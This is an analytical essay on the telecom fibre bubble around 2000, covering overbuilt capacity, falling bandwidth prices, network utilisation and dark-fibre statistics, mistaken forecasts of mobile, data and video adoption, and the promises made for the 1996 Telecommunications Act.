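Suppose ten carriers each plan to win 20% of the traffic between two cities. Even if all ten forecast total traffic correctly, together they will build twice the capacity the route needs. If they also expect traffic to grow eightfold in a year when it only doubles, they will overbuild by another factor of four, leaving the route with eight times the capacity it needs. No carrier could find the first mistake by checking its own traffic forecast, because that mistake depends on what the other carriers are building.

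Economists call this a fallacy of composition. In an extreme case from local service, the market shares projected by competitive local carriers added up to 20 times actual demand, according to *Irrational Exuberance*, a strategy+business article by Booz & Company consultants. The article openly relies on anecdotes and gives no source for the figure. It also doesn't make clear how much of the excess came from overlapping shares and how much from overestimating the market. But the same pattern appeared between cities, where about 40 companies had Internet backbones, with many parallel links on the major routes.

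A good traffic forecast was not enough to protect Global Crossing. According to Odlyzko (2023), in *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble*, its business plan made the roughly correct assumption that demand would double each year. He learned this when lawyers consulted him in litigation after the crash. The company planned to sell transatlantic capacity to newcomers whom the established carriers would otherwise overcharge, and it assumed that rivals would have trouble getting undersea fibre, cable-laying ships and permits. But rivals, encouraged by the much higher growth figures in circulation, got them anyway. This hurt Global Crossing even though it had not believed those figures, and its own expansion on land added to its problems.

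Company maps exaggerated how much digging these networks duplicated. Carriers often swapped or leased fibre along one another's routes, so a single trench could appear in several "national networks". In *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001*, Hogendorn (2004) separated the miles each carrier owned from those it shared, and market entry looked much more moderate. Hogendorn concluded that entry was excessive only in swaps and leases, not in physical construction. But this conclusion rests on a test for strategic behaviour, such as building early to keep rivals out. Carriers that honestly overestimated demand could pass the test and still have built too much. Sharing a trench also didn't reduce the number of companies trying to sell capacity along it.

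### The fall in bandwidth prices

With so many sellers, prices collapsed. Mark (2002), in *Bandwidth Price Plunge Nearing End?*, reported figures from TeleGeography, a research firm that tracks network capacity and prices. Prices between major cities in the United States and Europe had fallen about 70% a year for three years. A year's lease on a 155-megabit line between New York and Los Angeles fell from $1.8 million in 2000 to less than $150,000 in early 2002, a drop of 92%, or about 71% a year. Dreazen gave a similar average fall of 65% a year.

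At these rates, a carrier had to more than triple the capacity it sold each year to keep its revenue steady. If it only doubled the capacity it sold, in line with traffic, its revenue would fall by 40%.

Cheaper technology caused part of the fall in prices, so the fall alone does not prove a glut. Better evidence is that by 2002 prices had reached or dropped below carriers' costs. A carrier that has already paid for its cable gains from selling a circuit at any price above the small extra cost of running it, even if that price will never cover the cost of the cable. TeleGeography's analyst Stephan Beckert said that short-term costs and "the fear of bankruptcy court" were now setting prices. Buyers were also poorly informed, and the highest price for a given circuit was often four times the lowest.

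TeleGeography thought the surplus could not push prices much lower, and on the main routes this soon proved right. The New York to Los Angeles price rose 27% between June and September 2002, according to Lightwave's *Long-haul bandwidth prices stabilising on key routes* (2002). Some of the most aggressive carriers had withdrawn from part of their markets, and customers had begun to care whether a supplier would survive. Prices kept falling across the Pacific and within Asia, where new cables were still coming into service. The price collapse eased on the main American routes while most of the fibre was still dark, which makes sense if carriers had to spend heavily before they could sell capacity on it.

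### Whether new capacity filled up

Many people in the industry believed that carriers could not build too much capacity because users would always fill it. In an April 1998 report recommending Level 3, Jack Grubman, an analyst at Salomon Smith Barney, compared bandwidth to an attic and wrote that "no matter how much bandwidth is available, it will get used". If he was right, traffic should have jumped whenever a carrier enlarged a congested link.

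The doubling of JANET's link to North America in May 1998 is a good test, because the network's daily figures let us compare whole weeks. In the seven days from Wednesday 20 May, 1,684 gigabytes crossed from the United States to Britain. In the seven days from Wednesday 3 June, after the upgrade, the total was 2,018 gigabytes, an increase of only 20%. That figure probably overstates the effect, because one of the earlier days was a bank holiday. Comparing individual days, Coffman and Odlyzko put the increase at less than a third.

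Weekend traffic rose by only 5%. This suggests that the old link had hardly limited traffic except during busy working hours. JANET had some suppressed demand, as its press release claimed, but far too little to fill a second line.

Odlyzko's figures for SWITCH, the Swiss university network, cover almost five years, which gave users more time to adjust than a single fortnight would. Traffic from the United States grew 88% a year, while the capacity of the link grew 165% a year. Over the period, traffic rose about 20-fold and capacity about 100-fold, so utilisation fell to about a fifth of its starting level.

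After SWITCH tripled the link's capacity in December 1998, traffic grew faster for a short time, but it rose only 42% between November and January, even though the old link had been losing more than 20% of data packets at peak times. Two further upgrades in 2000, from 64 to 155 megabits per second and then to 310, produced no comparable surge. Similarly, traffic at the University of Waterloo in Canada roughly doubled each year over seven years and responded little to large increases in capacity.

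These universities should have been the best case for Grubman's theory because their users were technically skilled and already had fast connections. But some universities restricted what users could do, and Waterloo's growth slowed to 55% in 1999 partly because of new limits on individual users. Traffic might have grown faster without these restrictions.

Coffman and Odlyzko agreed that users would eventually fill new capacity, but not immediately. They found much stronger evidence that faster connections increased use in people's homes. Customers who switched from a modem to a cable or telephone-line broadband connection spent 50 to 100% more time online and downloaded five to ten times as much data. But only about 3 million American households had broadband at the end of 1999. Carriers had added capacity mainly between cities, and most home users still reached it through a modem.

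### Why data networks run mostly empty

Low utilisation is normal for a data network. People want a web page or a file to arrive quickly, so they pay for a fast link even if they use it only for a few seconds at a time. Odlyzko compared this to buying a powerful personal computer and leaving it idle more than 99% of the time. As bandwidth gets cheaper, customers buy more speed than they need on average, and utilisation falls further.

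Traffic peaks also keep average utilisation low. Lightwave's *Up and down with the analysts* (2001) quotes an estimate by Simon Leopold of Merrill Lynch, based on anecdotes, that data traffic could spike to 20 times its average. A link with such peaks would be full at its busiest moment even if its average utilisation were only 5%. Large backbones have smaller peaks because they combine the traffic of many users. Laser Focus World put these peaks at three to four times the normal level, which would still limit average utilisation to 25–33%.

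Carriers also need spare links in case a cable breaks, and they have to buy equipment in large steps. Standard speeds rose by factors of four, from 622 megabits per second to 2.5 gigabits and then to 10. If a carrier upgrades a link to the next speed whenever its average utilisation reaches 50%, utilisation drops to 12.5% on the day of the upgrade. If traffic doubles each year, utilisation takes two years to return to 50% and averages about 27% over that period. Even a carrier that forecast everything correctly would therefore leave almost three-quarters of its capacity unused on average.

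Real networks were often emptier than that. AboveNet was the only large American Internet provider to publish detailed statistics, and Coffman and Odlyzko recorded average utilisations between 10 and 29% on its long-distance links from March 1999 to April 2001. Utilisation fell from 29 to 12% in four months in 2000, when AboveNet added a lot of capacity. Abilene, a research network connecting American universities, ran at 1.5% of capacity in June 2000 and 4.1% in April 2001. Its traffic was growing more than threefold a year, but nobody had expected it to fill the network, which its members had built partly to test applications that needed very fast links.

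A statistic such as "5% used" means little without a normal level for comparison. Michael Ching, Leopold's colleague at Merrill Lynch, put average utilisation between 1985 and 1990 at about 15%. Yin of RHK estimated that traffic in late 2002 used 5 to 15% of the capacity of fully equipped Internet backbones. By this standard the networks were somewhat emptier than usual, but below-cost prices and bankruptcies are stronger evidence of a glut than the percentages.

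### Checking the dark-fibre figures

Figures for fibre are easy to misread because the same cable can be measured in several ways. In an example from the FCC, two cables of ten fibres each run 100 miles along the same route. They count as 100 route miles, 200 sheath miles (the total length of cable) and 2,000 fibre miles. The large totals from the boom are fibre miles. The Christian Science Monitor's *Laying down the line* gave a figure of 78 million miles of "cable", which would circle the earth more than 3,000 times, but the trenches carriers had dug were far shorter.

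The percentage of fibre "used" is ambiguous, because it can refer to strands, to the capacity of the equipment already installed, or to the potential capacity of all the fibre with the best equipment attached. TeleGeography estimated in early 2003 that 10% of fibres carried traffic and that 10% of the channels on those fibres were lit, so 1% of potential capacity was lit. If the lit channels were on average 15% full, traffic would have used 0.15% of potential capacity. The same network could then be accurately described as 10%, 1%, 15% or 0.15% used.

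Dreazen wrote in 2002 that only 2.7% of the installed fibre in the United States was in use, and credited the figure to TeleGeography. It probably refers to potential capacity, though most readers would take it as a count of strands. If it were a count of strands, the share in use would have had to rise from 2.7% to 10% within a few months, when carriers had little money for equipment. TeleGeography must have used a different method for its later estimate of 1%.

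In March 2001 Merrill Lynch published a nearly identical figure for a different quantity, estimating that traffic used about 3% of available capacity on average. The estimate did not allow for backup capacity, which Leopold put at about 40% of a typical network. Internet News' *Railroad Shakeout A Precedent For Telecom Companies?* gave the figure as 2.6% and described it as the share of newly laid fibre "in use", although it measured average traffic, not how much of the fibre was lit.

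The 85% figure is easier to trace. In the *Wall Street Journal* article *Why the Glut In Fiber Lines Remains Huge*, Young (2005) reported researchers' estimate that about 85% of American fibre lines were still dark. Young separately reported that less than 5% of total capacity was in use. Young does not name the researchers, but their estimate is in line with other counts of strands.

| Share in use | What it counts | Source |
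|---|---|---|
| 22% | Strands on 22 routes between large US cities, 2001 | TeleChoice, in Channel Futures |
| About 25% | Strands in US backbones, about 2002 | TIA, in Lightwave |
| 10% | Strands carrying traffic, early 2003 | TeleGeography, in Laser Focus World |
| About 15% | Strands in the United States, 2005 | Young |
| About 3% | Average traffic as a share of available US capacity, 2001 | Merrill Lynch, in Lightwave |
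| 2.7% | Probably potential US capacity, 2002 | TeleGeography, in Dreazen |
| 1.3% | Lit share of potential capacity into Chicago, early 2003 | TeleGeography, in Laser Focus World |
| Under 5% | Total capacity of all US fibre, 2005 | Young |

The evidence supports only the lower end of the popular claim that 85 to 95% of the fibre was unused. Smith (2025), in *Everyone's wondering if, and when, the AI bubble will pop*, said this much of the fibre laid in the 1990s was unused four years after the crash, but gave no source. The lower end matches Young's count of strands. The upper end may come from his figure for capacity, or from earlier claims such as one in Deseret News that only 5% of fibre in the ground was active. It may also come from Kosseff (2002), who found in *Amid Telecom Ruins, a Fortune is Buried* that at most 5% of the fibre in Oregon was in use. Nobody seems to have counted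 95% of the nation's strands as unused in 2005, so the upper figure is best dropped.

A route could also be short of equipment even when most of its fibres were unlit. Channel Futures (2001) reported that TeleChoice, a consulting firm, found an average of 690 fibres on each of the 22 routes it studied, with about 150 lit. Yet according to eWeek, TeleChoice judged 63% of the routes to be "at or near capacity" and called the glut largely a myth. The two findings are compatible if TeleChoice measured capacity by the equipment already attached. But TeleChoice also warned of a coming shortage of fibre, which did not occur.

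### What became of the fibre

By 2005 dark fibre was cheap. Young reported that lines sold for $350 to $400 a mile on average, and some for as little as $35. Leasing a desirable route cost about half what it had in 1999 or 2000. Comcast, the cable television company, was assembling a national network to depend less on satellites. Small phone and Internet companies, banks and trading firms also bought lines. The University of Minnesota and three other universities planned their own link to Chicago, partly for engineering experiments that they could not run on a rented network.

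Fibre was cheap, but equipping a line between New York and Los Angeles cost millions of dollars, and running it cost another $45,000 to $50,000 a month. Few organisations moved enough data to justify the expense, and many leased capacity from carriers such as Level 3 instead.

US companies also sold undersea and foreign networks at a large loss. The OECD estimated that between 2000 and 2004 they sold more than $30 billion of international telecom infrastructure to foreign buyers for about $4 billion, according to Caslon Analytics. The new owners could charge less than the builders because they had to earn a return on only about an eighth of the original cost.

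Forecasters did poorly at predicting how long the surplus would last. In 2001, Merrill Lynch's analysts expected utilisation to return to 15% in about two years. Coffman and Odlyzko thought that supply and demand might roughly balance "in a few years" if traffic kept doubling, although Odlyzko's slides from the same year predicted that absorbing the glut would take a long time. In 2005, less than 5% of total capacity was in use, about the same share as in 2001, even though traffic had grown many times over. Better equipment had kept raising the capacity of the fibre already in the ground, and some bankrupt carriers had kept running networks that many people had expected to close.

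Demand for international capacity grew 22-fold in seven years during the 2000s, or about 55% a year, according to TeleGeography figures in Cablefax. Operators met it largely by adding wavelengths to existing fibre. In early 2003, cables across the Atlantic had 2.7 terabits per second of lit capacity and a potential capacity of 12.3. Demand growing at 55% a year would have filled them in about three and a half years. But about 15 years passed after the bust before TeleGeography's *The Irrational Exuberance of Submarine Cable Bubbles* described several new cables being laid across the Atlantic and Pacific, on routes where its analysts had expected a longer wait. Upgraded equipment presumably allowed the existing cables to carry much of the extra demand.

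On land, companies laid comparatively little fibre for most of the 2000s. In 2011 they installed 19 million miles in the United States, the most since 2000, according to *Dark Fiber Is Lighting Up* in Communications of the ACM. Much of the earlier fibre was still unused, though nobody knew how much, and much of the new construction went to places and buildings that the boom's networks had never reached.

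The surplus did not end on a single date. Prices on the busiest American routes had steadied by late 2002, but plenty of strands were still unused a decade later. Odlyzko's impression, from talking to people in the industry, is that carriers left much of the fibre from around 2000 unlit because better fibre came on the market. He has asked network engineers for firm data, even if only from one large carrier. Carriers had commonly buried four conduits and pulled fibre through only one, and in at least some cases they later used the empty ones for newer fibre without digging again.

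## Forecasts of which services people would adopt

Even a carrier that knew exactly how fast traffic would grow had to guess which services customers would want. That meant predicting whether people would adopt a service, how quickly, and what they would use it for. Forecasters often combined all three into a single number for a single year, so a forecast could be right about one and badly wrong about another.

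In 1945, an official at the FCC told the *Saturday Evening Post* that millions of Americans would soon be using "handie-talkies" and that licensing them "won't be difficult". FEE's *We Could Have Had Cell Phones 40 Years Earlier* (2017), an article from a free-market foundation, blames regulators for the delay that followed. The FCC did not set aside radio frequencies for cellular phones until 1982, and the country did not have a million subscribers until 1987. The official correctly predicted that people would want the service but was about four decades too early.

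### Mobile phones

The most quoted forecast, usually attributed to the consulting firm McKinsey, is that the United States would have only 900,000 mobile phone subscribers by 2000. According to WatersTechnology's *Toward Mobility*, AT&T hired McKinsey in 1980 and decided from this forecast that mobile phones had little future. So What?'s newsletter article *When McKinsey told AT&T that smart phones were a small market* presents the 900,000 as a forecast for the whole world. Its title refers to smartphones, which nobody was selling in the early 1980s, so this version is not very reliable.

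An earlier account, written in the mid-1990s by the business professors Sheth and Sisodia, credits the forecast to AT&T's own Bell Labs and does not mention McKinsey. The most specific version is in Covell's company history, *AT&T Wireless Services, Inc*, which recounts that Craig McCaw, who ran a small cable television company, found the projection in 1981 in a document AT&T had filed with the FCC. The number therefore traces back to AT&T. McKinsey may have done the work behind that filing, but the evidence for its role comes from later retellings.

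AT&T lost its cellular business in January 1984, when an antitrust settlement split off its local telephone companies and the mobile licences went with them. The forecast was therefore at most part of the cause. Davis, in *Cellular Mobile Telephone Services*, describes how AT&T had proposed a cellular system in 1971, tested it on 2,000 customers in Chicago from 1979, and set up a subsidiary to build networks across the country. That subsidiary won the first licences. Low expectations may still have made AT&T more willing to give up the licences. The FEE article argues that the company had convinced itself mobile service would add little to its sales.

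McCaw saw the same projection as a reason to invest. Licences then cost about $4.50 per person in the area they covered, and he used AT&T's figures to persuade banks to lend against the licences. In 1989, according to Covell, his company paid $350 per person for control of another firm's licences, and in 1994 AT&T bought McCaw's company in a deal worth $11.5 billion. A forecast that was about a hundred times too low could still support a good investment because the licences were so cheap.

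Forecasters kept underestimating mobile phones after the service had started. Before the first commercial network opened in Chicago in October 1983, it was forecast to sign up 7,000 to 10,000 subscribers in its first year. Gregson's *Cellular licenses* reports that an estimated 4,000 to 5,000 people had placed orders within a week. In *Mobile phones*, a 1984 *Fortune* article, Leinster expected nearly a million American subscribers by 1990 even if prices stayed high. According to RCR Wireless' *15 Years of Cellular Service Shows What Has Changed and What Hasn't* (1999), analysts in 1993 predicted 25 million subscribers by 1997, while people in the industry were joking about the early forecasts. The table compares these forecasts with Coffman and Odlyzko's counts for June of each year.

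| Source of forecast | Year made | Year forecast | Subscribers forecast | Actual subscribers | Actual ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T, in Covell | 1981 or earlier | 2000 | 900,000 | 97 million | 108 |
| Leinster | 1984 | 1990 | Nearly 1 million | 4.4 million | Over 4 |
| Analysts, in RCR Wireless | 1993 | 1997 | 25 million | 48.7 million | 1.9 |

The errors shrank partly because the later forecasts covered fewer years, but the analysts of 1993 also had much more data. The country had 13.1 million subscribers that June, so a forecast of 25 million four years later implied growth of only 18% a year. Annual growth had not been below 39% since 1985. If the analysts had assumed 39%, they would have forecast 49 million, which was almost exactly right.

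Forecasters in the early 1980s had no such record, and subscriber numbers for the older mobile telephone service were misleading. That service used a few powerful transmitters and had very few radio channels. In 1976 the Bell network in New York had room for just 545 subscribers. These numbers made the market look tiny, although people could wait years for service. Cellular networks removed the limit on capacity by dividing a city into small cells and reusing the same channels in many of them.

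Early forecasters were also picturing a different product from the one people later adopted. Leinster described the new industry as "phones in cars", and a phone cost $2,500 in 1984, according to Fortune's *When cell phones were a hot new industry* (2020). The ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, observed that as phones became lighter and cheaper, people took them out of the car and carried them in bags and pockets. Sheth and Sisodia reported that the price of the cheapest portable phones had fallen below $100 by the mid-1990s, and that the average subscriber's monthly bill had dropped from $197 in 1985 to about $70.

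The main customers also changed, from business users to personal users. AT&T had designed its Chicago trial partly to predict how many firms in each line of business would take up the service, so the trial could have measured business demand perfectly and still missed most of the eventual market. In 1988, business users still bought 71% of the mobile phones sold in the United States and personal users 25%. By 1994, personal customers slightly outnumbered business ones. Smart Business reported a survey from about 1999 in which 64% of customers used their phones mainly for personal needs and only 20% mainly for business.

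### Services that disappointed

Forecasters were also often too optimistic about new services. Telephone companies kept returning to video calls because voice calls had succeeded and adding a picture seemed an obvious improvement. Coffman and Odlyzko noted in 2001 that even business videoconferencing had grown far more slowly than its promoters had forecast. Video calls became common later, when people could make them at little extra cost on phones and computers they already owned. The promoters were wrong about when people would adopt the service and how they would pay for it.

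Interactive television followed a similar course. In the early 1990s companies promised "500 channels to the home", including films on demand, over new networks of fibre and television cable. Coffman and Odlyzko write that this led to large financial losses and serious disappointment. People did eventually watch films on demand, but mostly over the Internet. As late as 1993 and 1994, most experts expected the "information superhighway" to be a patchwork of networks, with the Internet as only one of them.

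Some technologies failed because an older rival kept improving. ISDN, a digital telephone line for both voice and data, became a standard in 1984 and looked very promising. Jain wrote in *ATM Networking* in the mid-1990s that it was still unavailable in most places. Where it was available, it offered 64 kilobits per second, but by then an ordinary modem reached 28.8 or even 56 kilobits per second on an existing line, with no extra monthly charge. A forecaster who compared ISDN with the modems of 1984 would have overestimated its advantage.

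The backers of ATM, short for asynchronous transfer mode, were more ambitious. They wanted one kind of network to carry voice, video and data in 53-byte packets, from offices to long-distance links. European and American engineers had settled on that packet size in the 1980s as a compromise, with telephone calls in mind. It suited video poorly, since a single high-definition frame needed about 50,000 packets. Jain, who worked on ATM, reported a survey that asked users whether they would buy ATM or Ethernet, the usual technology for office networks, if both offered the same speed at the same price. They chose Ethernet because they already knew it. Ethernet won, and Odlyzko's *High-tech bubbles, technology diffusion, and how to prepare for the next techno-mania* uses the number of research papers on each technology as an example of misplaced bets.

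Jain concluded from several such failures that a successful network technology needs low cost, high performance, an application people badly want, completion on time, products from different makers that work together, and compatibility with older equipment. This helps explain why experts were too hopeful. If a technology has an 80% chance of meeting each of the six conditions, and the chances are independent, it has only a 26% chance of meeting them all. The conditions are probably related, which would raise the figure, but a technology can look strong on every count and still be more likely to fail than succeed.

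Iridium, the best known of the satellite phone systems, failed even though its planners correctly predicted that many people would pay to make calls away from home. In 1995 the FCC had recently licensed several satellite systems and thought they might "greatly increase" the availability of mobile service. Iridium, which Motorola backed, used 66 satellites to reach callers anywhere on Earth. It began commercial service in November 1998 and filed for bankruptcy in August 1999, with far too few customers to pay its debts. By then, ordinary mobile networks had spread so widely that few people needed a satellite to make calls away from home.

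Mobile data was also slow to arrive. In a 1994 book included in Elon University's collection of predictions, Bill Eager wrote that wireless data could bring in nearly $10 billion a year in the United States by 2000. He based this potential partly on the rapid growth in mobile phone subscribers. But those subscribers wanted to talk, and their growing numbers were weak evidence of demand for data. In August 2000 the FCC still found "only a limited number of mobile data services" in the country.

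Even so, investors' expectations stayed high. European companies spent more than $100 billion on licences for third-generation (3G) networks, which could carry data much faster than earlier ones. Early in 2001 the investment bank Unterberg, Towbin projected that the number of wireless data users would grow from about 30 million in 2000 to 600 million within five years, according to RCR Wireless' *#TBT*. The bank projected this growth of 82% a year even though it said there was "no consumer market today for wireless data".

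Consumers were slow to adopt mobile Internet services. The ITU called take-up in Singapore "lukewarm", although all three of the country's mobile operators held 3G licences. In December 2002 AT&T Wireless postponed its 3G service to the end of 2004 and cut the launch from 13 cities to four. Early customers also used mobile data in unexpected ways. When strategy+business surveyed 473 companies about the wireless Internet, more than two-thirds were using it mainly for their own employees. Consumer demand became enormous once people had smartphones, but this came too late to bear out many of the forecasts or recover much of the money invested because of them.

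### When data would overtake voice

Forecasters did much better with services that people already used. In October 1998 Coffman and Odlyzko predicted that data traffic would overtake voice traffic on American long-distance networks around 2002. Other predictions ranged from "it has already happened" to 2007.

They estimated how much traffic each kind of network carried at the end of 1997 and how fast it was growing, and assumed those rates would continue. The fourth column of the table applies their growth rates for three more years, and the last column gives the estimates Coffman and Odlyzko published in 2001. All traffic is in terabytes a month.

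| Network | End of 1997 | Annual growth | Extrapolated to end of 2000 | Later estimate for end of 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice | 40,000 | 8% | 50,000 | 53,000 |
| Internet | 2,500 to 4,000 | 100% | 20,000 to 32,000 | 20,000 to 35,000 |
| Private lines | 3,000 to 5,000 | 15 to 20% | 4,600 to 8,600 | 6,000 to 11,000 |
| Other public data networks | 500 | 100% | 4,000 | 3,000 |

If the same rates continue, data as a whole passes voice between early 2001 and early 2002, and the Internet alone does so between late 2001 and the middle of 2002. Odlyzko later reported in *Implications for the Long Distance Network* that data had overtaken voice in 2001 or 2002. He was judging his own forecast, partly with his own estimates of traffic, so this is not an independent test. But the voice figures came from official statistics, and even a twofold error in the estimate of Internet traffic would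 have shifted the date by only about thirteen months, because the ratio of Internet to voice traffic was growing by a factor of about 1.85 a year (2 ÷ 1.08).

An error in the growth rate would have mattered far more. If Internet traffic had been doubling every 100 days, it would have passed voice traffic around the end of 1998.

Rival forecasters also went wrong by confusing traffic with capacity. *InformationWeek* reported in 1998 that data networks would match the capacity of voice networks in 2000. By Coffman and Odlyzko's count, data networks had already passed voice networks by the end of 1997, with an effective capacity of about 445 gigabits per second against 350, though they carried less than a quarter as much traffic. Voice links were about 33% full on average, while companies' private data lines were only 3 to 5% full. Another analysis got the crossover point wrong because it assumed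 that both kinds of network were about equally full.

Coffman and Odlyzko used similar reasoning to reject a popular fear that telephone calls would overwhelm the Internet if they moved onto it. The telephone network used 128 kilobits per second for each conversation, counting both directions. At a quarter of that rate, all the country's long-distance calls would have totaled 10,000 terabytes a month, a volume the Internet was on course to carry within two years anyway. Odlyzko reported that Internet calls were still a tiny fraction of backbone traffic in the early 2000s.

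Jain had reached much the same conclusion about voice from surveys of private networks. Voice made up 75% of their traffic in 1985 and 56% in 1990, with 39% projected for 1995. On that trend, its share would be negligible by 2010. He expected the trend to last because people can talk for only so many hours a day, while computers can exchange data without that limit.

### The forecast about streaming video

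Odlyzko was right about traffic growth when most of the industry was wrong, but he and Coffman made a poor forecast of what the traffic would consist of. Many engineers in 2001 were planning for networks full of streaming media, which is video and sound played as it arrives. Coffman and Odlyzko thought such traffic was "not likely to dominate".

They had good reasons. The Internet had grown on email, web pages and files, although experts had predicted for decades that video would fill data networks. Disk storage was getting cheaper so quickly that people could download a film, save it and watch it later. Users of Napster, a service for swapping music files that started in 1999, already did this with songs. By late 2000, Napster accounted for about a quarter of the traffic on many university networks. The two researchers also expected machines such as security cameras and medical sensors to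 exchange so much data that no person would ever look at most of it.

If total traffic doubles every year, even a fast-growing service can shrink as a share of it. Traffic from email and online discussion groups at the University of Waterloo grew 12-fold between 1994 and 2000, yet fell from a quarter of the university's Internet traffic to about 5%. Coffman and Odlyzko expected streaming traffic to grow in a similar way while its share fell.

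Streaming video instead became the largest source of Internet traffic, though the sceptics were largely right about the engineering. Odlyzko predicted that video would drive traffic growth but would travel mainly as file transfers, and that companies could keep copies on local servers to reduce traffic on long-distance links. Today's streaming services usually cut a programme into short files, send them a little ahead of time, and store copies near their viewers. They do not need the guaranteed, perfectly timed delivery that many network designers had planned for.

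Even with that distinction, the main forecast was wrong. Coffman and Odlyzko expected people to save files and play them later, as they did with music from Napster. Most viewers instead watch a programme as it arrives and never keep a copy. Odlyzko also wrote that television signals "will not fill much of the Internet pipelines", which is wrong whether the signals are called files or streams.

His own figures show how easily video could dominate traffic. He calculated that if traffic grew 100-fold over the decade, American backbones would carry about 3 million terabytes a month by the end of 2010, or 10 gigabytes per person. Digital cable television used about 2 megabits per second, or 0.9 gigabytes an hour, so someone who watched one hour a day would have needed 27 gigabytes a month, almost three times that average. If traffic had doubled every year instead, the average would have been roughly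 70 to 120 gigabytes. Watching an hour a day would have used between a quarter and 40% of that, and watching several hours a day could have used all of it.

Odlyzko expected most programmes to stay on ordinary television for at least ten years, because people change their entertainment habits slowly. He predicted this delay more accurately than what followed it. Internet traffic growth had slowed by the time viewers moved online, so video took a much larger share of traffic than it would have if the total had kept doubling.

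### Why later growth is easier to forecast

Coffman and Odlyzko observed that new communication services were hard to predict, but that those that caught on often grew at a steady rate for years. The growth rate that forecasters around 1970 projected for modems seems to have also held for data transmission through the 1980s and most of the 1990s. But writers of the time misjudged which services would drive this growth, expecting them to include electronic cash, distance education and the Picturephone, AT&T's video telephone.

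Once a service has caught on, its growth is steadier because it depends on millions of separate decisions. People buy when the price falls far enough, when their friends have the service, or when their old equipment wears out. These decisions don't all happen at once, and the unusual ones tend to cancel out. Before launch, the whole forecast can depend on a few unknowns, such as whether a rival will improve or people will enjoy using the product. In his slides on technology bubbles, Odlyzko wrote that predicting technology is hard and predicting human reactions to it is "far harder".

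Past products give some help in predicting how fast people will adopt new ones. According to Odlyzko, successful consumer products that don't need large investments take about ten years to spread widely. Colour television reached 75% of American homes in roughly that time, and music CDs took about as long to become the leading format. The web browser took over in under two years, which was rare, but many Internet companies planned as if it were normal. Webvan, which delivered groceries, tried to build a huge distribution network within a year or two and went bankrupt when customers were slow to come. A typical adoption time applies only to products that succeed, however, so nobody could have used it in 1984 to predict whether ISDN would succeed.

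The first few years of sales are also a poor guide. Mobile phone subscribers in the United States rose from 200,000 in June 1985 to 500,000 a year later, an increase of 150%. Growth then slowed, as it had for modems after 1970, to 39–47% a year in the early 1990s and 25–28% from 1996 to 2000. In 1995 the FCC predicted only that mobile services would keep growing at double-digit rates for several years, and it was right.

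Asking people what they will use is also an unreliable way to forecast adoption. In early 2000, when half of American adults already had a mobile phone, Gallup found that another 23% said they would never get one. Many of them must have changed their minds, since mobile phones later became nearly universal. If people can misjudge their own future use of a product that half the population already owns, their answers about one that nobody has tried are even less reliable.

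Forecasts for an established service still depend heavily on the assumed growth rate. According to Coffman and Odlyzko, some people in 1998 claimed that the number of Internet users was growing by 20% a year, and others claimed 50%. The Commerce Department counted 62 million American users in April 1998. At those rates, there would have been about 100 million or 180 million by the end of 2000. The actual number was about 150 million.

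Steady growth also has to slow as a service runs out of new customers. The 39% rate would have predicted mobile phone subscriptions well between 1993 and 1997, but extending it to 2003 gives about 360 million American subscribers, more than the country's population. Coffman and Odlyzko applied the same check to the Internet in 1998. Traffic might grow a hundredfold or more over the next decade, but there were not enough people on Earth for the number of users to grow that much, so most of the growth would have to come from each person using more data.

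## Forecasts of competition, revenue and profit

Correctly forecasting traffic and adoption was not enough to predict who would make money. That also depended on how many companies competed, what they could charge and how much they had borrowed. Politicians, analysts and executives made confident forecasts about all of this, and most were wrong.

### What supporters promised for the 1996 Act

Congress passed the Telecommunications Act by 91 to 5 in the Senate and 414 to 16 in the House. When it passed, Clinton (1996) promised consumers "lower prices, better quality, and greater choices". A week later, he described the law as opening competition between local telephone, long-distance and cable companies (*Statement on Signing the Telecommunications Act of 1996*, 1996). The next day, he predicted "many, many thousands of high-wage jobs" (*Remarks in a Roundtable Discussion With Families on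 the V-Chip*, Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents, 1996). The Justice Department (1996) expected "robust competition" in local telephone and cable service. Bell Atlantic, one of the big local telephone companies, promised lower prices "almost immediately" in its press release *With Telecom Reform Bill Signed Into Law* (1996).

Supporters promised that consumers would save $550 billion over ten years, according to *The Fallout From the Telecommunications Act of 1996* (Wexler, 2005), a report for the campaign group Common Cause. Lower long-distance bills would account for $333 billion of this, lower cable bills for $78 billion and lower local phone bills for $32 billion, which leaves $107 billion unexplained. Industry supporters also predicted up to $2 trillion of economic growth and either 1.4 or 1.5 million jobs (Wexler gives both figures).

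The largest of these promises, $333 billion in savings, was bad news for investors in long-distance companies. The companies would collect about $33 billion a year less for the same calls. They could make up the loss only by selling far more calls or moving into other businesses.

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 was supposed to let companies enter each other's markets. The regional "Baby Bells", the local monopolies created by the break-up of AT&T, would gain the right to sell long-distance service. In return, long-distance companies and newcomers could lease parts of the Bells' networks to sell local service. Reed Hundt, who chaired the FCC at the time, calls this swap "more poetic than practical" in his chapter of *The Telecommunications Act of 1996 at 30* (Jamison, 2026), a collection from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. Hundt also writes that the Clinton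 administration wanted competition to increase investment even if companies built redundant networks, but he now thinks that policymakers did not adequately anticipate the boom and bust.

### What happened to competition and prices

According to Beresford and colleagues, the number of competitive local carriers in operation fell from 330 to 150 during 2001. Wexler quotes a 2003 calculation by Senator John McCain, an opponent of the Act, that consumer prices had risen 17.4% since January 1996, while local phone rates had risen 23.2% and cable rates 47.2%. After inflation, local service had become about 5% more expensive and cable about 25%. Long-distance prices fell, so the Act's supporters were right about at least the direction of the largest saving they had promised.

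The results for jobs and growth are harder to judge. Wexler compares the promised jobs with the half a million that telecom companies shed between 2001 and 2003, but those losses followed several years of hiring, so they do not show the net change since 1996. She also compares $2 trillion of promised economic growth with a $2 trillion fall in the companies' market value, which is a different quantity. The economist John Mayo, writing in Jamison's collection, is much more positive. He counts over $2 trillion of private investment in the industry since 1996 and finds that prices have fallen significantly. He cautions that the Act's effect is hard to isolate because the Internet and mobile phones spread over the same years.

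People disagreed about why local competition failed. Wexler blames the Bells, which accepted the Act and then fought in court to keep their networks closed. The Economic Policy Institute's *FCC Policies Stymie Telecom Industry* (2004) blames rules that "strangle" the established companies, and holds those rules partly responsible for the loss of 380,000 jobs across the economy. The rules were complicated. Sidak reports that the FCC took more than 600 pages to explain how it would price the parts of a network that a newcomer could lease. After 1996, the FCC's annual page count for decisions and other documents nearly tripled. The Supreme Court did not uphold the pricing method until 2002, after many of the newcomers had failed.

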